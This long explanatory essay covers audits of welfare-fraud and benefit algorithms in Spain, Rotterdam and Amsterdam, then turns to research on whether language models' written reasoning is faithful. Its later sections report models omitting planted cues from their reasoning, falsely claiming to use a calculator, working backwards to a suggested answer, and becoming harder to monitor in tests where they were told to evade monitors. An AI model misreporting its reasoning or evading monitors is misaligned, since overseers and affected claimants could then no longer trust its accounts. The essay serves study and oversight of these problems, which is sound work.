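The code also doesn't show what people do with the result. The first judge said that when BOSCO lacks the data for a calculation, the applicant can send in documents rather than simply losing the discount. The ministerial order quoted by the Tribunal Supremo describes a harsher procedure, in which the supplier rejects the application and passes on the reason BOSCO returned. Somebody would have to examine the suppliers' records of those applications to find out what happens in practice.

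The case was about access to information. The National High Court had expressly said that the lawfulness of the checking procedure was outside the dispute. The Tribunal Supremo had to decide whether the government must provide the code. The court recorded the alleged error about widows as part of Civio's argument, but did not decide whether BOSCO had made it, and did not review any individual refusal. A widow who thinks BOSCO wrongly refused her still has to complain to the consumer authorities. If the code proves her right, the ministry or the suppliers will have to search their records for others refused for the same reason, because most of them won't know they have anything to complain about.

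## Rotterdam and Amsterdam: what outsiders learned from whole welfare-fraud models

Civio could look for errors in BOSCO by comparing its results with the regulations on who gets the discount, but no law states which welfare recipients are likely to be cheating. Cities that want to predict this usually train a model on past investigations. The source code then shows how the model was trained, but not which patterns it learned. To find out whom the model flags, outsiders need the trained model itself and some records to run through it.

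Journalists obtained most of this for two Dutch cities. Rotterdam used a model to score real welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Amsterdam built a model meant to be fair and easy to read, then tested and abandoned it in 2023.

### Rotterdam's 500 decision trees

From 2017, Rotterdam ranked its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients with a model that the consultancy Accenture had helped to build. The technical details come from *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, published by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The model turned 315 facts about a person into a score between 0 and 1. The facts included age, gender, neighbourhood, language skills, relationship history and caseworkers' comments on the person's appearance. The city usually investigated the 1,000 to 1,500 people with the highest scores. Some only had to show bank statements or proof of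 address, but others were visited at home by investigators who reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

Rotterdam's model was a gradient boosting machine that combined 500 decision trees, each correcting errors left by the trees before it. Each tree applied up to nine yes-or-no tests to a person, and the answers led to an end point, called a leaf, that held a number. The model added up the person's 500 numbers and scaled the total to produce the score.

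An invented model with three trees shows how this works:

| Tree | Result of the tests | Number added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 30, with money problems | +0.20 |
| 1 | Under 30, without money problems | +0.10 |
| 1 | 30 or older | −0.10 |
| 2 | Has not passed the Dutch language requirement | +0.15 |
| 2 | Has passed it | −0.10 |
| 3 | Parent under 30 | +0.05 |
| 3 | Parent aged 30 or older | −0.05 |
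| 3 | No children | 0.00 |

A 28-year-old mother with money problems who has not passed the language requirement gets 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.40. The formula from the housing benefit example converts this into a score of 0.60. If she were 35, her total would be 0.00 and her score 0.50, so the seven years change her total by 0.40. For a woman with no children and no money problems, the same seven years change the total by only 0.20. A reader therefore cannot look up a single weight for age, as they could in a logistic regression.

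With three trees, a reader can still work this out by hand, but Rotterdam's model had 500, which could contain up to 4,500 tests. A reader could follow one person through every tree and get exactly the right score, but she would be left with 500 small numbers and no usable account of what put this person near the top of the list. Age would appear in many trees in combination with other facts, and many trees would make sense only as corrections to earlier ones.

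### How the journalists got the files

In *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023), Lighthouse Reports says it made more than 100 freedom-of-information requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities it contacted, only Rotterdam was willing to share its code. The city's first reply contained the code used to train the model, the list of inputs, performance evaluations and a handbook for data scientists. Getting the model file, which lets anyone with the right software calculate scores, took about a year of negotiations and the prospect of a court case.

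Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy. Instead, it sent a web page of histograms, charts that show how often each value occurs. The journalists found the rows of data behind the charts in the page's code. The rows contained no names, phone numbers or postcodes. The city said this "should not have happened" and asked the journalists to delete the data. The journalists consulted privacy experts and lawyers, then decided to keep the data for the analysis and delete it after publication.

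Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, points out that the public did not get a full picture of how the model worked until six years after its introduction. Rotterdam had already suspended it in mid-2021, after the city's own tests found bias that the city could not remove. The journalists published in March 2023, so their reporting did not prompt the suspension, although some later accounts credit them with ending the system.

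### Changing one fact at a time

Lighthouse Reports, working with the magazine *WIRED*, could now rerun the model. Braun and colleagues made two kinds of comparison. For a simple comparison, they scored the people in the training data as they were and checked, for example, whether women scored higher than men. For a controlled comparison, they scored two copies of the data, one with everyone changed to a man and the other with everyone changed to a woman. Everything else stayed the same, so any difference in the scores came from the gender input. They counted people as flagged if they scored above the cutoff for the top 10% of the training data, following the city's definition of high risk.

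The two comparisons could give very different results. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among the flagged people as in the data overall. But when the journalists changed the data to make everyone the parent of one child, the factor was only 1.09. Most of the excess therefore came from other facts that parents tend to share, such as having been in a relationship. For gender, the simple comparison understated the effect. Changing gender alone made a difference of almost 0.02, but women scored on average only 0.01 higher than men because other facts partly offset the effect.

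Age had a much larger effect. Changing it alone moved the average score from 0.45 to 0.559, with the youngest scoring highest. The model also flagged about 2.2 times as many people when Braun and colleagues set everyone's Dutch to poor as when they set it to good. The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers using language to select people as high risk to be indirect discrimination on the basis of origin. Rerunning the model could measure the effect of language, but showing that the city should not have used language took a legal argument.

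Some facts about a person can't sensibly be changed without changing others. Someone recorded as a parent, for example, must have at least one child. The journalists found more than 130 such dependencies. Even after allowing for these, they may have created some profiles that match few real people, such as a person over 60 with a young child. The model will still produce a score for such a profile, but the score is of little use.

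The journalists also changed several characteristics at once. A mother with money problems was almost three times as likely to be above the threshold as a man with the opposite characteristics, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely as a single Dutch man. The journalists deliberately built these profiles from characteristics that already raised the score, so the figures show how strongly disadvantages could add up, not how much typical recipients differed.

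In practice a recipient's place on the list mattered more than her score. Braun and colleagues did not have the city's real list, so they estimated the ranks of their invented people by placing them among 30,000 random scores, generated using the average and spread that Rotterdam had given them.

The accidental release left out the results of past investigations, which was its most serious gap. Without them, the journalists could show that the model flagged women more often, but not whether its flags were more often wrong for women. A defender of the model could reply that high-scoring groups had broken the rules more often. Braun and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that even a higher recorded rate of violations might reflect where investigators had looked.

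### The records behind the scores

The training data gave good reason to doubt the scores. People under 27 make up 6.93% of recipients, and Braun and colleagues calculate that a representative set would have included about 880 of them, which implies about 12,700 records in total. The actual set included only 52, so the model had very few examples from which to learn how the youngest recipients behaved. Age was nevertheless the most important input, with almost three times the influence of the next one.

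The training records came from earlier investigations, and the city had selected only some of the people in them at random. It had investigated others because of anonymous tips or as part of "theme" investigations of a whole group, such as all the young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. About half the people in the training data had broken some rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample. If tips uncovered more fraud than theme investigations did, and more of the tips concerned women, the model would learn to associate women with fraud even if men and women cheated equally often. The data also listed many recipients' language as "0", and the city admitted that it did not know what this meant.

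Rotterdam's own evaluation found that the model was 50% better than random selection. If this refers to the share of investigations that found a broken rule, about 32 of every 100 people flagged would have broken one, compared with 21 of every 100 picked at random. The other 68 people flagged would have been investigated despite having broken no rule. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the performance data for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing".

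The city's code included a script to check whether people of a particular gender, age, district or relationship status were over-represented among the high scores. Rotterdam confirmed that it had not used this script, although it later found bias through similar tests.

Checking the model's inputs would have been simpler and might have revealed the bias much earlier. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025), in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that the bias was visible in the choice of inputs, which covered language, neighbourhood, household and past partners. Outsiders can ask why a city treats poor Dutch as a sign of fraud without examining the model's 500 trees. But a list of inputs doesn't show how much each one matters. Being single appears on the list alongside being young, for example, yet it had little effect on the score. The list they analysed also came from a public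 letter of 2021, so outsiders could not have used it before the model went into use.

### Smart Check, a model designed to be read

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019. Caseworkers already screened each welfare application and sent suspicious ones to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. Harry Bodaar, a policy adviser and former fraud investigator, accepted that the city had in this sense "wrongly harassed people". This account comes from the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*.

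Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of its investigations. It estimated that Smart Check could keep up to 125 people out of debt collection and save €2.4 million a year. Catching an error at the application stage can spare people from repaying money they have already spent. Rotterdam similarly argued that the longer a mistake lasts, the more unpleasant the outcome for the resident.

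Smart Check was an explainable boosting machine, which also uses small trees but learns a separate curve for each input, sometimes with a few extra terms for pairs of inputs. A reader can look up how much a third registered address, for example, adds to the score. The model used 15 inputs, including assets, previous benefits and the number of addresses on file, and flagged applications that scored above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid substitutes for them, such as postcodes.

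This makes an individual score much easier to explain than in Rotterdam. A reader still can't tell from the curves whether the model is biased, because they don't show which groups have more addresses or fewer assets. Amsterdam had to compare the flags with the results of investigations to find that out.

Amsterdam tested the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff re-examined the applications it had flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* reports that the model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. Applicants with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as those with a Western one. The model was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women.

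The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which agencies seldom do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Without this comparison, people might have assumed that the existing process was neutral.

To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data of 3,400 past investigations, making some records count more than others as the model learned. Among people whose applications had deserved investigation, it gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. For applications that had not deserved investigation, it did the opposite. Nationality was not an input, but the reweighting weakened the link between a high score and facts that were more common among non-Western applicants. Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same share of wrong flags. In the city's internal tests,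 the model also appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

### Two measures of fairness

Amsterdam had chosen to equalise the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that unnecessary investigations harm people, so no group should suffer more of them than another. The original model wrongly flagged a larger share of non-Dutch applicants than of Dutch applicants. Measuring the share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged would have made the model look worse for Dutch applicants instead. Of the Dutch applicants it flagged, 39.6% had done nothing that deserved investigation, compared with 33.3% of the non-Dutch applicants it flagged.

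As a hypothetical example of how this can happen, suppose two groups have 100 applicants each, but more of group A's applications contain serious errors.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with serious errors | 50 | 20 |
| Original model: flags | 50 | 20 |
| Original model: wrong flags | 10 | 4 |
| Adjusted model: flags | 42 | 25 |
| Adjusted model: wrong flags | 7 | 7 |

In the original model, one in five flags is wrong in each group, so a flag is equally reliable in both. But 10 people in group A face a needless investigation, compared with 4 in group B. The adjusted model leads to 7 needless investigations in each group. With that model, 17% of the flags in group A and 28% of those in group B are wrong, so an investigator would have reason to trust a flag less when the applicant belongs to group B.

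Lighthouse Reports slightly overstates the case by describing such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed when the groups' true rates differ. The office could return to the original model but investigate only 20 of the 50 people it flagged in group A, chosen by lot. On average, each group would then have 4 needless investigations, and one investigation in five would be needless in both. But the office would miss 34 of the 50 faulty applications in group A and only 4 of the 20 in group B. It would satisfy both measures but create a new inequality, which might also cost the city a lot of money.

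Outsiders who have the model and every result can calculate all these figures but still have to choose between them, as in the American dispute over predicting reoffending. An applicant who fears a home visit may care most about needless investigations, while an investigator may care more about whether a flag is reliable. The city at least put its choice and its reasons on record, so others could challenge them.

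Outsiders could also look for inequalities the city had missed. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap in how reliable flags were for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants had grown after the reweighting. Among applicants who had done nothing wrong, full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be flagged, and this gap widened too. A city spokesperson said its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

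### The objections and the pilot

The strongest opposition came from the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and their advocates. The city presented the plan to the council in late 2021, well before using the model on live applications, and in March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. According to Openresearch.amsterdam, a city research platform, the council objected that using age and similar inputs was discriminatory, that processing personal data was out of proportion to the few irregularities it would find, and that the city's algorithms lacked transparency and democratic control. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3%.

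In response to its advice, the city removed age and reduced the number of inputs, but it carried on with the project, which the data protection officer and the consultancy Deloitte had approved. According to the Pulitzer Center's account, elected city councillors heard about the project only in March 2023, the month the city had set for the pilot to start.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, doubted that reweighting could fix the problem. A model might flag migrants and non-migrants equally often overall and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain postcodes. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical because the groups get smaller and chance affects the results more.

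The 2023 pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals more likely than non-Dutch applicants. Lighthouse Reports also found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly better than the old process at finding applications that deserved one. Lighthouse suspects that the threshold of 0.56 was too low, because more than half the training cases had deserved investigation, a far higher share than among ordinary applicants. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of flags, but the low threshold does not explain why the bias reversed.

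The city's account on Openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. It reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, while the bias analysis was inconclusive. The accounts also differ on what the model was compared with. The Pulitzer Center says a human reviewed each application at the same time, whereas Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process. If Lighthouse Reports is right, nobody knows how caseworkers would have handled the same applications, which makes the model's results harder to judge.

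Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. The city could not rule out discrimination, and he later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. The project manager had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

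Amsterdam then returned to relying on its caseworkers, whose decisions it had also found to be biased. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, was uneasy that ending the pilot left this bias in place. His concern is fair, and the evidence for it came from the city's own test of its caseworkers. Members of the Participation Council had said all along that the existing process discriminated too. Still, caseworkers' bias was not in itself a reason to keep the model, which had produced a similar bias in the pilot. The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has repeatedly postponed it.

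The national Algorithm Register's entry on Smart Check, *Researchworthiness*, contains little of this. It marks the model as out of use since September 2023 but gives no results from the pilot. It still includes the city's claims from before the pilot that the model treats almost all groups more equally than the existing process and is better than staff at choosing whom to investigate.

### Privacy, gaming and partial access

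Authorities often refuse to release such models because fraudsters might learn to avoid detection. The seriousness of this risk depends on the model's inputs. People can't change their age to lower a Rotterdam score, but they could send the city fewer emails or avoid telling a caseworker about money problems. If they hid those problems, they could miss out on the caseworker's help. In Amsterdam, applicants might hide assets to lower their scores, but the rules already give them a reason to do that, and investigators can demand their bank statements.

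Companies' trade secrets are another common reason for refusal. Feathers reports that some American agencies released contracts requiring the supplier of a fraud-detection product to test it, then refused to release the test results, calling them proprietary or confidential. Withholding the results is harder to defend than withholding the model, because results alone would reveal much less about how to copy or evade it.

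Privacy is a stronger objection, at least to releasing the training data. Removing names does not make a row of 315 facts anonymous. A neighbour who knew a woman's age, district, number of children and relationship history might recognise her and then see what caseworkers had recorded about her.

One way round this is synthetic data, invented records that imitate the patterns in the real ones. Braun and colleagues made a synthetic version of Rotterdam's data mainly to check that their results did not depend on testing the model on its own training data. Because the synthetic version is fully anonymous, other people can use it to repeat the tests. When they changed only gender, being female raised the score in both datasets. But in the simple comparison of men and women, men were slightly more likely to be flagged in the synthetic data, while women were more likely to be flagged in the real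 data. The synthetic records were therefore useful for rerunning the model with altered inputs, but less reliable for comparing the actual groups.

Amsterdam ran the journalists' tests on its own computers instead of sharing its applicants' records. It returned totals for eight demographic groups, covering the training, pre-pilot and pilot data, before and after reweighting. The totals included the investigation results that had been missing in Rotterdam, so the journalists could calculate how often flags were wrong without seeing anyone's file.

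They still had to trust the city's figures. Lighthouse Reports saw no sign of manipulation, and the results largely matched the city's internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and its new figures for the reweighted model differed from those in its published bias report by more than rounding could explain. An auditor with the power to inspect the records could have looked for the cause.

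## Experiments on whether a language model's written reasoning shows why it answered

The journalists who examined the Dutch welfare models had to work out from numbers why a model flagged someone, whereas a language model can put its reasons into sentences. Many recent language models, known as reasoning models, do so routinely because their developers trained them to write a long text before answering. Suppose a benefit office gives such a model a claimant's file and asks whether to investigate her. Before answering no, the model might write that her rent has risen but the new figure matches her lease, and the office can save all of this text.

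This written reasoning looks like the ideal log because it is in plain language and seems to show how the model got from inputs to output, which the office's ordinary log did not record. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build written reasoning into a model or dataset also present it as a way to make the model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the share was 38%, although that is only 16 of 42 papers.

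Written reasoning is faithful if it reports what actually produced the answer. Reasoning can be sensible, and even lead to the right answer, without being faithful. A language model writes one word at a time, and each word depends on everything before it, including the file, the question and the reasoning so far. The reasoning can therefore influence the answer, but the file can also influence it directly, in ways that don't appear in the reasoning.

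### Planted cues

Most tests plant a cue in the question, because a model makes billions of internal calculations for every word, too many for researchers to simply compare with the written reasoning. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and note the answer, say B. Then they ask it again with an added line, for example that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A, the added line is the likely cause, because nothing else has changed. They then check whether the reasoning mentions the professor. If it gives only other reasons for choosing A, they count it as unfaithful.

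faithfulness rate = switched answers whose reasoning mentions the cue / all switched answers

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they put the right answers in a recognisable position in the prompt's worked examples, or attributed an answer to an authority. The models' answers shifted accordingly, but their reasoning never mentioned the cue.

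In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lanham and colleagues cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. If the answer stops changing after the second sentence, the model had probably settled on it before writing the rest. They warn that reasoning written after the answer is settled can still be faithful. For example, a model might settle on "investigate" because of a high rent and then truthfully write that the rent was the reason.

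The best-known figures come from *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025), who planted six kinds of cue in exam questions. According to Young, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue in 25% of the cases where it had influenced the answer, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The texts that left out the cue were longer than those that mentioned it, so a long and detailed text is not evidence of an honest account. Further training improved the rates a little, then stopped helping.

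Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and 41,832 runs, or seven runs per question for each model, one without a cue and one with each of the six cues. The cue changed the answer in 10,276 runs. In those runs, the reasoning acknowledged the cue between 39.7% of the time (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). A model's family and training predicted this rate better than its size did.

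The rate at which the cue was acknowledged in the reasoning also depended on the kind of cue. It was only 53.9% when the cue appealed to the model's tendency to agree with people. A caseworker in a benefit office could accidentally introduce this kind of cue by writing "looks like fraud to me" in the file.

These percentages depend heavily on how the cases are classified. Young classified the same 10,276 cases in three ways, and the rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For cues that invited agreement, some of the methods agreed with each other hardly more often than chance. Comparing rates from different studies is therefore risky, although no change of method would make 25% a reassuring figure.

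If the office saved the final answers but discarded the reasoning, it would lose most of the evidence that a cue had played a part. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgements of the cue in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A keyword match doesn't prove that the text gave the cue its due weight.

A model's reasoning can also omit some kinds of hints more often than others. Young cites an experiment in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes reasoning that stated the question contained no hint, although a hint had affected the answer.

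The test may be less informative for newer models. Anthropic, Claude's developer, reported that Claude Opus 4 used such clues much less often than its predecessors, and in some settings hardly at all, which leaves few switched answers to examine. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, disputes that the method is obsolete. Ignoring a professor's opinion on an exam question is an improvement, but it doesn't show that the model would report whatever does influence it. This matters for decisions about benefits, where many facts in the file are supposed to influence the answer.

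### Omissions and what they prove

Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the cue test counts reasoning as unfaithful when it is only incomplete. A model's calculation runs along many paths at once, so any account short enough to read has to omit most of them. On questions that required several steps, many of the texts that failed the cue test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. Models also mentioned the cue much more often when they were allowed more computation for answering.

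This is a fair objection to calling the models deceptive, but it helps a claimant less. If the reasoning cites her rent but omits a neighbour's anonymous tip that decided the case, she will prepare her appeal against the wrong point, whether researchers call the text incomplete or unfaithful.

She also couldn't run the test herself. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) cites the view that faithfulness tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works inside. In the cue test, researchers learn what influenced the answer by rerunning the model with a line removed. They know which line to remove because they added it, but in a real file nobody has marked the decisive line.

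In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) tested models without planted cues by asking them pairs of questions whose answers must be opposite. For example, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash was asked whether the Ajay River in India lies south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It answered no in 198 of 200 runs, and one text gave the correct reason, that India is in the northern hemisphere. The correct answer to the reversed question, whether the salt flat lies south of the river, is yes, but the model answered no in 126 of 200 runs. The reasoning this time was that "south of" means little for places on different continents. Each text looks plausible to someone who hasn't read the other.

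The full test had 4,834 such pairs, and each of 15 models answered every question ten times. To exclude random errors, the researchers counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model got one question right at least 50 percentage points more often than the other. The model also had to favour yes or no across that type of question, and its errors had to be in the same direction. GPT-4o-mini had the most unfaithful pairs, at 13.49%. DeepSeek-R1 had 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, when it wrote out its reasoning first, had 0.04%, or two pairs.

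DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did very badly in Chen and colleagues' cue test, but this doesn't conflict with Arcuschin and colleagues' results. Chen and colleagues measured how often the reasoning mentioned an improper influence, counting only cases where that influence had demonstrably changed the answer. Arcuschin and colleagues used ordinary questions and measured how often the model systematically contradicted itself. A small bias that seldom changes an answer would produce a low rate on the second test even if the reasoning never mentioned it.

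Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that the contradictions might arise because changing the wording changes which facts a model recalls. But they also found signs of the lean towards yes or no inside the models before the reasoning began. A benefit office could test its model in a similar way by asking in one run whether a claim needs investigation and in another whether it can be paid without one. This would expose a model that answered no to both, but not one that was consistently harsher on claims from a particular neighbourhood and never mentioned it.

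### How a model added 36 and 59

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tried to examine the calculation inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a replacement model that imitates Haiku using 30 million "features", many of which correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. For a given prompt, they drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features strengthened or weakened one another to produce the output.

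Because the graph describes the replacement model, it is only a hypothesis about the real one. To test it, the researchers suppress or swap a feature in the real model and see whether the output changes as the graph predicts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, it answered Sacramento. Texas was therefore a real step in the calculation, although the model had not written the word.

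The researchers then asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word. It gave the right answer, 95, using two calculations at once. One estimated the size of the result by adding something near 36 to something near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95, the number nearest to 92 that ends in 5.

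When asked how it had added two numbers, the model replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, but the researchers found that the model had not used it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) suggests that this is because the model learned to explain sums by imitating people's written explanations, but had to develop its own way of doing them.

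The carried 1 in the reply correctly shows why 95 is the right answer, but it is a false explanation of how the model got there. A claimant could likewise receive a sound argument for a refusal even though that argument played no part in the decision. This hardly matters in arithmetic, because a sum has one right answer. But where an official has discretion, there may be reasonable arguments for either result, and the claimant needs to know what actually determined the decision.

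In the addition example, the model explained its answer only after giving it. Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning written before the answer. In one problem, the model had to find the square root of 0.64, and the graph showed that it used the square root of 64, as its text indicated. Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't work out directly. The model wrote that it had used a calculator, but it had none. The researchers found no sign of a calculation, though they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

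They then added to the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4. The next step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and wrote that the cosine was 0.8 (4 divided by 5). When the researchers suggested a different final answer, the model's reasoning arrived at that answer instead. A model told of a caseworker's suspicion might likewise produce the intermediate findings needed to confirm it.

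A medical example is closer to a routine official judgment, because the model had to weigh a short list of facts. The prompt described a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, abdominal pain and abnormal liver tests, and asked which other symptom to check for. The model answered "visual disturbances" before writing any rationale. Features for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, were active inside the model, although the word was not in the prompt. When the researchers suppressed these features, the model suggested asking about decreased appetite instead, which would fit a gallbladder disorder.

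The model then named pre-eclampsia in its rationale, so the main point was faithful. It did not mention that the pregnancy had influenced its answer more than any other fact, or that features for gallbladder disorders had also been active. An official might well leave out as much from written reasons, but someone challenging the decision would want to know about the alternative and why the model did not choose it.

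These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then they captured only a small part of what the model did. According to Anthropic, analyzing a prompt of a few dozen words took a few hours of human work, and a benefit file can run to many pages. The method also does not explain the model's attention, the mechanism that moves information from one part of the text to another. It could show that the model worked backwards from the suggested 4, but not why the model used the suggestion, which may be the main thing a claimant needs to find out.

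### Tasks that require writing

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, replied in August 2025 that written reasoning can be very informative despite these failures. It gave models questions they could answer only with the help of a clue. When a model needed written reasoning to use the clue, the text almost always contained enough for an automated monitor to notice its use, according to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025).

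Suppose the benefit office asks a model to calculate an overpayment over 14 months in which the rent changed three times. If the model can't do this without writing down intermediate sums, its later steps depend on those sums. An inspector can check them and has good reason to believe that the model used them.

A model can make many routine administrative judgments without writing out any reasoning. It can say in a word whether a landlord's letter looks genuine or a file suggests an undeclared partner, much as Claude 3.5 Haiku named the next symptom to check. If it does write reasoning for such a judgment, METR's finding is no evidence that the text shows what influenced the answer. Longer tasks can also contain short judgments. If the claimant's brother sends her €200 a month, the written calculation may show the model adding €200 to her income 14 times, but not what made it treat the money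 as income rather than a loan.

An office could test which of its tasks require the model to write out its reasoning. It could have the model answer each of a few hundred old files twice, once with written reasoning and once immediately. If the answers are nearly always the same, the model didn't need the text. As Lanham and colleagues' warning implies, that wouldn't prove the text false, but the office could no longer rely on METR's argument.

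METR's purpose also differed from a claimant's. It wanted to know whether monitors could catch models reasoning about complex harmful actions, and a single revealing sentence is enough for that. A claimant needs to know that the text has left out nothing important, which no number of revealing sentences can establish.

### Reasoning that has become harder to monitor

Written reasoning can become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, reports that Astra has lower monitorability than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which means that someone reading its reasoning is less able to detect what the model is doing. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to include anything incriminating. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes OpenAI's more detailed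 model card, which calls the decrease "substantial".

The findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI had told Astra to evade its monitors. The company found no sign that the model hides messages in innocent-looking text, and it considers Astra less likely than Sol to break safety rules. An office that asks about a rent increase isn't telling the model to hide anything, so the tests provide little evidence of how faithful Astra's reasoning would be on an ordinary file. But they show that an agency can't assume a newer version will be as readable as the one it checked. OpenAI concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond examining its written reasoning.

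Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) discusses looped transformers, models that pass their calculations through the same layers several times before producing a word. The experts it interviewed feared that other companies would eventually take the technique so far that people could no longer follow a model's reasoning at all, though they did not necessarily think it had made Astra harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard. If models come to do more without writing out their reasoning, METR's argument will cover fewer tasks.

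### Reading concepts that the model has not written

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic presented a tool that might recover some of what a model's written reasoning omits. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* calls it the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, after the mathematical term for a table that shows how much a small change in each input alters each output. Bownds (2026) explains in *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* that the lens measures how a pattern of activity inside the model affects what the model eventually writes, averaged over many contexts. The lens thereby identifies concepts that the model is "poised to verbalize", whether or not it writes them.

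Suppose the office's model recommends an investigation and its reasoning discusses only the rent. If the J-lens shows the concept "foreign" as the model processes the claimant's name, the office has a strong reason to look further, but not yet proof that her origin affected the recommendation. Because the lens works with averages, it shows what a pattern usually leads to rather than what it did in this case. To find that out, someone would have to suppress the pattern and see whether the recommendation changed.

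Finding nothing with the lens would prove even less. Gurnee and colleagues argue that only a privileged part of a model's activity is available for it to report and reason with, and that most processing is automatic. They compare this with theories of conscious access in the human brain. If they are right, the claimant's name could affect the result through automatic processing without the lens ever showing "foreign".

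The tool can at least be tried outside Anthropic. *J-Space*, an independent explanation, reproduces a small example on an open model. Other researchers are trying to reduce the hours of manual work that attribution graphs require. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups the parts of a graph and has a language model describe each group. It was tested on questions about state capitals, including the one about Dallas, where researchers already knew roughly what the steps should be. Nobody knows what steps to expect when a model judges that a file looks suspicious, so a plausible but wrong description would be hard to spot.

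### Evidence about a single referral

For a single decision, rerunning the model on an altered file is often more useful than reading its written reasoning or examining its internals. In the earlier example, the claimant's file contained an anonymous tip, but the model mentioned only her rent when it recommended an investigation. Because language models usually choose their words partly at random, a single rerun would prove little. Suppose the office runs the file 100 times with the tip and 100 times without it, and the model recommends an investigation in 80 of the runs with the tip and 30 of the runs without it.

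If these figures are typical, the model would have made at most 30 of the 80 recommendations without the tip, so at least 50 depended on it. The chance that the tip made the difference in her case is therefore at least 50 in 80, or about 63%, though the model's written reasoning in her case never mentioned it. The figures don't show how the tip influenced the model, which might have treated it as evidence in itself or read the rent increase more suspiciously because of it.

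It is hard to know which facts to remove. If the file contains 50 facts, testing each one with 100 runs takes 5,000 runs. Testing every pair, in case two facts matter only together, takes another 122,500. The facts mentioned in the written reasoning are sensible ones to try first. The J-lens might help find others that the reasoning left out.

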